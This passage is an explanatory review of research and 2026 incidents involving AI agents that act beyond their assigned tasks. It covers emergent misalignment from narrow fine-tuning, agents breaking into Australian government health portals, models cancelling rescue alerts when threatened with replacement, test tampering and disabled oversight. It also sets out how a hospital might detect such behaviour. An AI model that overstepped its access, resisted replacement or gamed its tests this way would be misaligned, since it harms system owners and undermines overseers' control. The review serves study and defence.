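The model had not simply lost its safeguards. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that it refused to give a napalm recipe but suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom. Betley and colleagues also found that the code-trained model gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models they had fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests.

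Two further controls help explain the effect. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause misalignment. In the other control, the training answers were still insecure, but the users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on this version wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original version, but did not become broadly misaligned under ordinary questioning. The apparent reason for the insecure code therefore mattered as well as the code itself.

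### Bad medical advice and the "toxic persona"

Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports instead of the code. According to Quanta Magazine, their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were more coherent than the code-trained model. The errors in the medical data could be mundane. In one example, someone asks whether a new exercise routine and dietary supplements affect blood donation, and the answer is that both rule it out for at least six months.

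*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a later study by another group, tested a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and found that 360 of its 1,344 answers to questions outside medicine (26.8%) were misaligned. The rate was 34.5% for the model trained on financial advice.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated what changes inside the model. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had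 a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a certain kind of content. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the bad training, then tested the most likely causes of the misalignment by strengthening or weakening them. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

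The OpenAI team proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character when it first trains on huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning on bad advice could then strengthen a character who gives bad advice, because that makes the training answers more likely. The same character also lies, insults people and recommends crime, so the model would start doing those things too. The team got a similar result from reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, using only a score that rewarded wrong answers. Some of the resulting models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

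Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose internals are public. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. An experiment by Tice and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), gives little support to the idea that developers could solve the problem by leaving such stories out. Tice and colleagues varied the original training data in four ways, and narrow fine-tuning still caused misalignment in all four models.

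Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think it is misleading to explain emergent misalignment in terms of personas. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning examples. The less similar the question, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This pattern did not appear when they instead prompted a model to adopt an evil persona. They also found that removing the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made the medical model more misaligned, which is hard to explain if both models had adopted the same villainous persona.

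Both the cause and the measurement remain disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge or cut-off scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

None of this was an intervention outside the model's task. The models mostly gave bad answers to questions, and the answers did not show them pursuing a goal. One sample might recommend a crime and the next might be pleasant. But the experiments undermine the assumption that training a model for a narrow job leaves the rest of its behavior unchanged.

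A smaller experiment by the OpenAI team comes closer to the original worry, because it found behaviour that served an objective and that the researchers had not trained. The team studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming exercises by tampering with the tests that checked its code. This model scored 0% on the team's main measure of misalignment. But in scenarios where removing a safety check would help it meet an objective, it removed the check more often than a version that had not learned to cheat.

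### Which models change, and how easily they change back

Training on insecure code does not seem to make most models misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, which became misaligned, and on 12 models with public weights. They trained each of the 12 twice on insecure code and compared it with the same model trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, which were among the largest tested, became misaligned both times, and three more did once.

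By contrast, all 12 models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice. This is partly unsurprising because the test was about people's safety, which the models had learned from the medical data to disregard. Seven of the 12 also did worse on a separate test of truthfulness, which is further from the training data.

Schreiber and Goldstein had some success with stopping training early when the training data was insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before any misalignment was detectable. Stopping early never worked for the medical data, where misalignment appeared after 39% of the training on average. However, the skill they wanted to preserve there was giving reckless advice. A clinic wants its model to learn the format and tone of its letters rather than the mistakes in them, so it might lose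 less by stopping early.

Repairing a misaligned model looked easy at first. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original problem, reduced them to 0.5%.

The repair may be less reliable than those figures suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The model recovered after about 40 good examples and appeared to resist the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. They used only one base model, so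 this mainly shows how much a superficial difference in the data can affect the result.

More seriously, a repaired model can pass its tests and still be misaligned in certain situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

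They saw the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation:

| Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers when asked to reply in a coding format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

The last two columns used the same questions, except that one added an instruction to fill in a template that looked like the training data. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after training them on the insecure code. The models then passed the standard tests but could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. Even the educational version of the data left a hidden effect, which appeared when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

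### A clinic that trains on flawed records

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a general model to draft replies to patients, using 6,000 past replies, some of which are wrong. In the OpenAI team's experiments with a dataset of this size, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, which would be 1,500 of the clinic's replies. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5%, or 300 replies, when the usual tests still detected no misalignment.

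Real records probably carry less risk than those figures suggest. In those experiments, GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers on request, whereas a clinic's errors come from people who were tired, hurried or out of date. The same team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on genuine human mistakes, including vulnerable code and poor solutions to maths problems. As long as the resulting model still wrote coherently, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was only weakly active. None of these datasets contained clinical records, and the researchers did not rule out that more clearly malicious human data could have an effect. A model trained on a clinic's records is more likely to repeat the old mistakes than to become misaligned.

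When doctors find wrong replies in the records, their time may be better spent correcting them than deleting them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tested both approaches on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless conversation. Replacing a quarter of the bad examples with correct answers to the same questions reduced misalignment by about a third and improved the model's medical answers. Deleting those examples instead made little measurable difference. The test covered only one model, so the result may not carry over to others.

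The format of the training records may also matter. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as prose, without changing the content. Training on the code format produced less misalignment, and switching formats changed the rate of misalignment by about half on average. A clinic that trains a model on free-text replies to patients is using a format close to the riskier one.

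Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that the clinic should test the finished model using its own letterhead, templates and typical questions. General questions about boredom or money could easily miss a problem that appears only when a message looks like the clinic's own correspondence. The test also needs to be fairly large. If reviewers read 100 drafts and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean six harmful messages a day at a clinic that sends 200.

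### Agents that press on with the task

Instructions don't change a model's training, but they create a different problem. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), Shayegani, Hines and colleagues studied computer-use agents, which are language models that operate a desktop computer by clicking, typing and running commands. They found that these agents often pursue the user's goal whether or not it is safe, sensible or even possible, and named this tendency blind goal-directedness.

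The researchers wrote 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns, and ran them on nine models. They recorded how often an agent started the undesirable course of action and how often it finished.

| Pattern | Example | Set out | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | The user asks the agent to post the contents of a file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
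| Guessing when the request is unclear | The user asks for a script that tidies a folder; the agent runs one of two scripts without reading it and deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goals | The user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Claude Opus 4 set out on the harmful course least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5%. Two small models rarely completed it but set out on it in more than 80% of tasks, so they were safer only because they were less capable. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

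One of the nine models, o4-mini, also judged the runs. To check it, three of the researchers labelled 48 runs of one agent by hand, and the judge agreed with their majority view 93.75% of the time. It flagged every run they counted as blind pursuit and a few they did not, so the rates may be slightly too high. More importantly, the researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably brought out the behaviour, so an office worker who used such an agent for ordinary jobs would see it in far fewer than 80.8% of runs.

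In most of these tasks, the harm was part of what the user had literally asked for, so it does not count as an out-of-task intervention. The agents were too attached to the assigned task, which is almost the opposite of having a goal beyond it. But that attachment can also lead an agent to take harmful steps that nobody requested. One task asked for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, an area of disk that a computer uses as extra memory, on a machine with far less space than that. After failing through the ordinary menus, some agents chose powerful disk commands that nobody had told them to use, because the commands served the goal. In some runs, the computer could no longer start.

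The ward monitor that lowered the oxygen thresholds was likewise given a result to achieve and left to decide which means were acceptable. These experiments suggest that agents often decide badly. Shayegani and colleagues added prompts telling the agents to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect before acting. This reduced the behaviour, but a good deal of it remained.

### Reporting fraud without being asked

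A model can also leave its task for reasons that many people would approve of. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes a simulation in which the model worked as an assistant at a pharmaceutical company. It came across evidence that the company was falsifying clinical trial data and emailed the US drug regulator without anyone asking it to.

This behavior depended heavily on the prompt, which told the model to act boldly on its values and follow its conscience, even when that conflicted with routine procedures. A later controlled study, *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), compared several models on staged cases of misconduct. Whistleblowing rates varied widely between model families. Prompts that encouraged moral action raised the rates, while a more complex task or a detailed workflow lowered them. The same model may therefore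 behave quite differently in two hospitals that assign it the same job with different prompts.

The assistant's emailed report to the regulator was plainly outside its job and served the objective of stopping the fraud. It is less clear whether anyone intended it. Someone who tells a model to follow its conscience has invited it to take the initiative, though perhaps not to write to a government agency. If the prompt had only said to summarise the trial data, the email would clearly count as an out-of-task intervention, even with good motives, because the definition covers any objective, admirable or not.

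Such reports can be justified because falsified trial data can kill patients, and a human employee who found it might have a duty to speak up. The main objection is that a model may make false accusations. If a model checks 1,000 trials, five of them fraudulent, and reports 80% of the fraudulent ones and 2% of the honest ones, it sends about 24 reports, of which about 20 accuse innocent researchers. The model may also have seen only part of the record. Two identical blood results could mean that somebody invented a patient, or that a file was imported twice. A person could ask colleagues what happened, but a model with an email account and no colleagues has fewer ways to find out.

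A hospital can avoid much of this dilemma by telling the model in advance to send any suspicion to a named person in the research office, and giving it no means of writing to anyone else. Reporting to that person is then part of the model's job. This fails if the named person is committing the fraud, which is why human whistleblowers sometimes need an outside route, but the hospital could add a second internal contact before it lets the model write to regulators.

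### Simulated emergencies and the lesson of the chimpanzees

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, gave models access to a fictional company's emergency alerts. An executive who planned to replace the model became trapped in a server room with dangerous heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers stressed how contrived the situation was.

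*Nuclear Deployed* used 14,400 simulations of 12 language models in high-stakes roles, including some with nuclear weapons. The models sometimes took a catastrophic action and deceived others about it, although nobody had told them to do either. Some also disobeyed direct commands, and better reasoning often increased these risks.

These results appear closer to the original worry than any from fine-tuning, because a model that lets someone die so that it can keep running is pursuing a goal that nobody assigned. But whether the model was doing that depends on why it cancelled the alert, which a count of cancelled alerts doesn't show.

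*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research of this kind is repeating an old mistake. The paper, written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compares studies of "scheming" in AI with attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1960s and 1970s, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such stories and believed they were close to talking with animals.

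The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. They also suggested a simpler explanation for the apparent sentences, that Nim kept producing signs until he got the food or play he wanted. Nobody had ruled this out, because nobody had said in advance what would count as language.

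Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on AI: reliance on striking anecdotes, few control conditions, unclear theories, and language that assumes the model has human motives. They describe one experiment in which researchers told a model that nothing mattered except its goal, then showed it that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that the model is able to take such a step, which they call capability. It is weaker evidence of propensity, the tendency to do so without such prompting.

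In the emergency scenario, the model may simply have been completing a story. A rival appears, threatens the main character, and then falls into the main character's power. Thriller readers could guess what comes next, and the models were trained on many thrillers. Researchers could test this explanation by running the same scene with an executive who has no plans to replace the model. If models cancelled the alert in 60% of runs with the threat and 5% without it, the threat would clearly matter. If the rates were 60% and 55%, self-preservation would explain very little, but the result would be even worse for a hospital or company that relied on the alerts, because models would often cancel them without any threat.

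That last possibility points to the best answer to the criticism. Someone choosing software for emergency alerts needs to know whether it will ever cancel a real alert, and a single failure in a contrived test helps answer that, whatever caused it. Summerfield and colleagues accept more of this than their title suggests. They say they want better methods because the risks deserve to be taken seriously, and they note that agents already form subgoals nobody gave them, such as downloading a software library to finish a coding job.

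Their criticism also applies to some studies more than others. Betley and colleagues' educational examples kept the insecure code and changed only the reason for it, which is the kind of control Terrace would have wanted. The whistleblowing study varied the prompt and the task. A single dramatic transcript, such as the email to the drug regulator, is the weakest evidence because it cannot separate the effect of the fraud from the effect of being told to act boldly. Actions that agents take on real systems avoid this problem because no researcher wrote the scenario.

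## What have AI agents done to real health and government systems?

In June 2026, an OpenAI model that was looking up a health statistic broke into part of a real Australian government website. No researcher had set up the situation to tempt it. OpenAI, the Australian government and outside researchers have since published enough to reconstruct much of what happened in this incident and at other public bodies.

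### The Medicare statistics portal

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service publishes totals, such as national spending on a type of medicine. Australian officials cited in Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) said the service was separate from the systems that handle individual claims and personal information.

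IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account. The company was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It asked the model research questions on many subjects, which it was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

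The model had trouble finding the figure. It then got into parts of the service that are closed to the public, where it examined technical information and source code. OpenAI says the model was still looking for the figure. The model also ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached any patient's records.

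In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them, and the other dates come from press reports.

| Date in 2026 (eastern Australia) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 am | The model enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
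| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and reports it to the national cyber security centre |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
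| 29 September | OpenAI apologises and publishes its account |

Most other accounts date the entry to 18 June, including Albanese's, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The difference is probably just due to time zones, since early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia was still 18 June in California.

The email came about twelve weeks after the entry and four weeks after OpenAI recorded the incident. It also seems to have understated the incident. In September, OpenAI told the agency it had no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

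OpenAI found the entry only because it had begun to review earlier training and evaluation runs, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The review also found activity at three other Australian bodies. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model retrieved configuration data, logs and website metadata. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved a reporting system's settings and aggregate survey results, and OpenAI was unsure how much of this the department had meant to make available. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which publishes national health statistics, agents downloaded figures that appear to have been public. They also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. OpenAI reports that the agents reached no individual crime or medical records at any of the three.

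By 6 October, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry, the count had risen to at least five federal and state websites. By then, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Access in the service of a question

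The model's entry into the closed part of the Medicare portal meets all three conditions for an out-of-task intervention. It was outside the model's task, which was to answer from published statistics. OpenAI did not intend it. It also served an objective, because the model tried this route after easier ones had failed and kept searching once inside. A random fault would be unlikely to lead towards the missing figure.

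Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". That fairly describes its persistence, but it was pursuing the objective OpenAI had assigned. Access to the portal was an instrumental subgoal, like the ward monitor's access to the threshold settings. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had deleted data or arranged to get back in later, and a system whose goal was access itself would have had reason to arrange a return. The case is good evidence that a model will overreach in pursuit of a task, but it gives no sign of an aim that would have continued after the question was answered.

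OpenAI could test this further by running the same question with the figure published in an obvious place. If the model then never explored the closed part of the portal, it had sought access only to get the answer. If it still explored there, something else would be contributing. The maze experiment with the locked door was a test of this kind, and the agent sometimes picked up the key even when the key was useless.

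The case also weakens Eric Drexler's argument that a system with a bounded task has no use for subgoals because the task ends too soon. A single research question is about as bounded as a task can be, yet the model still carried out a break-in while working on one. However, Drexler was writing about long-term subgoals, and the break-in only had to be useful before the model gave its answer.

Almost everything known about the model's objective comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the event looks. An outsider would need the full record of the run to check OpenAI's account. It is also unclear from the statement quoted by IT-Online whether the model ever found the figure, how OpenAI would have scored its answer, and how often models given the same question stopped without breaking in. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs. Incidents affecting a hundred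 or so organisations would be a tiny share of those, but OpenAI had not finished the review, and one organisation may have received thousands of attempts.

Only the model's instructions were narrow. It had internet access and the skill to find weaknesses in websites. Kwon told the inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", so it may not have required exceptional skill. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments. Its public products have more safeguards than the experimental model, so they would probably do this less often, but the case doesn't show how much less.

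### Ordinary lookups that turned into break-in attempts

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published evidence from outside OpenAI at almost the same time, on 23 September. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines public records from a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents had apparently been using the service to get around limits on their internet access. About 30,000 scans dated between November 2025 and September 2026 may have come from agents.

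The firmer evidence begins on 6 March, when an agent was looking for Thai statistics on drug enforcement. It first requested the data directly. When that failed, it tried going through another website, and when that failed too, it built a more elaborate workaround. In May and June, some agents that had failed to get data by normal means tried to break into the sites that held it: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of these agents had a task related to computer security.

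Cable and colleagues used shared targets, tactics and timing to link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a large group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. They did not directly link the New Mexico attempts to this group. They saw few break-in attempts at each site and no evidence that any succeeded. However, the public records can't rule out a success, because the service also runs private scans and agents may have used other routes. OpenAI later acknowledged failed attempts to get past access controls at the institute, which supports the finding about that site.

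The two sources give different orders of events. In Information Age's timeline, the agent tried the institute first, failed, and then turned to the Medicare portal on 19 June. The scan records date the attempts on the institute to 20–21 June, after the Medicare entry. Both could be right if agents tried the institute more than once. Information Age's order would mean that one agent moved from site to site until it found a way in, while the order in the scan records could reflect separate, unrelated runs.

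Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this behaviour over one or more training runs. In November they may only have been looking things up, by March they were finding ways around access limits, and by May some were attacking websites. If training rewarded correct answers regardless of how the model got them, the model would have become more likely to reuse any method that worked. That would be a misspecified reward, like the ward monitor's. Cable and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Harder questions or more capable models could produce a similar trend.

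A week later, Transluce published a second set of findings, which also drew on a Portuguese web archive. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. The requests included one crude, failed break-in attempt. The department told reporters it had seen no impact on its services.

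A log of requests doesn't record an agent's reasoning, so one usually has to guess its goal. Here, the agents were almost certainly trying to answer a question from a public test of web research. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those were for the combination of data needed to answer it.

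The Canadian case is less certain. The archive's records for 28 May and 9 June contain a total of 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, apparently for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen were attempts to find or use a weakness in the site, and these seem to have failed. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although the tactics resemble those of its agents.

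The researchers also found agents that aggressively used other US government sites, including one belonging to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, but did not try to break in. The agents often used the sites in unintended ways and sometimes violated the sites' usage policies, but the researchers found no case in these records where an agent reached non-public information.

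Other companies' models have behaved like OpenAI's. A volunteer's post from October, summarised on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page, describes models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok trying to get past registration and checks for automated visitors at the US Environmental Protection Agency while running public benchmarks. The volunteer did not establish that any of them got through. Avoiding a registration form is much less serious than entering a closed system, but these attempts suggest that the tendency to treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around is not limited to one company's experimental model.

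### Counting incidents on social media

Transluce's records come from agents that were mostly answering research questions. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) give a wider but less reliable picture in *Scheming in the wild*. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and wanted to know whether the "scheming" seen in laboratory tests also happens in ordinary use. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but their count also includes behaviour that is only "scheming-related", such as openly disobeying an instruction.

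They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts and was told to keep any doubtful ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence.

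| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 means that a transcript or screenshot makes scheming-related behaviour more plausible than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. About three quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, while 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

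In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the volunteer who maintained the library rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly tell it to do anything like this.

A less famous example fits the definition of an out-of-task intervention more closely. Someone asked a coding agent to create a demo account with realistic data. The free version of the app limited what the account could hold, so the agent used stored credentials to add a paid subscription directly to the live database. As in the Medicare portal case, the agent took access that nobody had offered because it helped finish the job.

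To check the model's scoring, two of the researchers' expert reviewers graded 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model agreed with their combined judgement at 0.77. This suggests that the model scored posts about as well as a person would. But 52 posts are far too few to measure rare mistakes, and the model scored 183,420 posts. If it wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to just 0.2% of them, those mistakes would account for about 370 of the 895 posts that scored that high.

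The number of incidents grew by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of only 1.7. An increase in people complaining about AI therefore doesn't explain the whole rise. Greater use of agents still could. If people ran five times as many agent sessions in March as in October, 65 incidents would become about 325 with no change in how the models behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate greater use from a change in the models' behavior, because they don't know how many sessions passed without incident.

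They also acknowledge that some screenshots may be fake and that many cases could be plain incompetence, especially the most harmful ones. In one of those, a user asked a coding tool to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. The tool probably ran the command on the wrong folder, which would make this a mistake rather than the pursuit of a goal.

In the study, coding assistants repeatedly released code to live systems after users had told them not to. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that these models may have acquired an implicit goal of producing code, and that any model specialised for one field could likewise acquire a goal of carrying out its task, even when someone restricts it. For example, a model trained to write discharge letters might keep sending them after the ward has told it to stop.

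The hypothesis is plausible but untested. A model that lost track of an instruction halfway through a long session would behave the same way, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations. Even if the hypothesis is right, the system was pursuing its assigned task too persistently, as the computer-use agents in *Just Do It!?* did.

### Why clinics have reported no cases

None of the incidents the study describes individually happened in a hospital, on a power grid or in a transport system. Its closest example from critical infrastructure is a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud computing business, after a coding agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Shaffer Shane and colleagues wrote that agents still worked mainly with code, data and software, where backups can often undo the damage. They expected the same tendencies to do more harm once agents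 handle critical infrastructure and physical processes.

In November 2026, Park and Newbold (2026) wrote of the Hugging Face break-in that "nothing comparable has been reported from clinical practice" in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, an editorial about nurse staffing. They had not surveyed incidents, so the remark is only the view of two informed observers at that time. The Medicare case does not contradict it, because the portal holds national totals and plays no part in treatment.

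A cyberattack later that month did lock people in Britain out of the online systems for pensions and other benefits, and the prime minister told MPs that AI had enabled it, as ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026) reports. If people used AI to mount the attack, as that description implies, they intended the disruption, and the attack counts as misuse.

The simplest explanation for the lack of clinical cases is that hospitals have few systems capable of producing one. Park and Newbold describe most clinical AI as narrow, supervised and confined to particular workflows. They cite a survey in which the share of US hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, but a predictor that only outputs a risk score can't search for login credentials. The share using predictive AI for scheduling rose faster, from 51% to 67%. Park and Newbold worry about what could happen if such tools began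 to act without approval. A system told to cut the cost of evening shifts while keeping recorded indicators within range might meet both targets but harm patients whose decline the indicators don't capture in time.

Poor detection could also explain part of the lack of reports. Services Australia did not notice the breach in June, and the government's investigation was to examine why its systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. OpenAI had records of what the model had done but learnt of the breach only in August, about two months late. It was looking by then because another company had noticed an unrelated break-in.

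A hospital would often be in a weaker position. The supplier may hold the records of an agent's steps, and staff who notice something odd may have no reason to suspect the software. Confidentiality also makes it less likely that anyone outside will hear of it, because a nurse can't post a screenshot of a patient's chart to ask whether others have seen the same thing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that X users tend to skew towards technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so their collection may under-represent uses of AI in healthcare and government.

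An example with invented numbers shows how many such events could have happened without a public report. Suppose a hospital has a 20% chance of noticing an event, and one in four noticed events becomes public, so each event has a 5% chance of becoming public. If ten events had happened, there would be a 60% chance that none became public. If sixty had happened, that chance would fall to about 5%. On these assumptions, the lack of reports is good evidence that hospitals have not had hundreds of such events, but it is compatible with a handful.

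## How would such behaviour look, and how could it be told from a fault?

A hospital can report an intervention outside a system's task only if someone there recognises it as one. The ward monitor's intervention would be hard to recognise because most of its effects would look like improvements.

Suppose the language-model version of the monitor has lengthened the gaps between readings and persuaded someone to give it access to the settings page. The manager sees that recorded alarms have fallen by two thirds. The nurses have fewer checks on their lists, and some patients now have readings every twelve hours instead of every four. The night technician remembers a polite request for access to carry out routine maintenance. A doctor in intensive care may feel that patients from that ward arrive sicker than they used to. There is no error message, and probably no one person has seen all of these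 signs.

The operator of a water treatment plant could be in the same position. If a system there were meant to reduce nuisance alarms, the operator might notice a quiet control panel, a chlorine sensor that now reports every fifteen minutes instead of every five, and a request for a maintenance login. The pumps and valves would be working normally.

The hospital could start by counting alarms per set of readings instead of per patient. That rate will not have changed if nurses are just measuring less often, but it will have fallen if the monitor has become better at avoiding false alarms.

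This check misses the lowered oxygen thresholds because they also reduce alarms per reading. To detect those, the hospital needs a measure that doesn't depend on the alarms, such as the number of unplanned transfers to intensive care. Transfers are rare, however, so a real increase could take a long time to detect. A ward that normally has four a month will have six or more in about one month in five by chance alone.

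### Rival explanations

At least seven explanations could lie behind the fall in alarms.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Changes in both directions, with alarms as likely to rise as to fall | Run the same records through a copy many times and see whether the answers scatter |
| Changed patient population | Fewer alarms on similar wards without the monitor too | Run last year's records through today's monitor; alarms should return to their old level |
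| Learned shortcut | Advice that follows an incidental detail, such as a ward's charting habits | Change only that detail in copied records |
| Wrong target | A better score through ordinary advice alone | Block long gaps on the copy; the monitor recommends the longest gap still available and tries nothing else |
| Hidden instruction | Odd behaviour only when certain text is present, in the prompt or in a patient's notes | Remove pieces of text one at a time |
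| Outside attacker | Logins or commands that don't appear in the monitor's own record | Switch the monitor off and see whether the changes continue |
| Pursuit of a goal | Different steps towards the same end, including steps outside the job | Block one route and watch for another, then make the step useless and see whether it stops |

Some of these can be true at once. For example, it would count as misuse if an attacker hid an instruction in a patient's notes and the monitor then pursued the attacker's goal with some ingenuity.

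Random error is the easiest to test for. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

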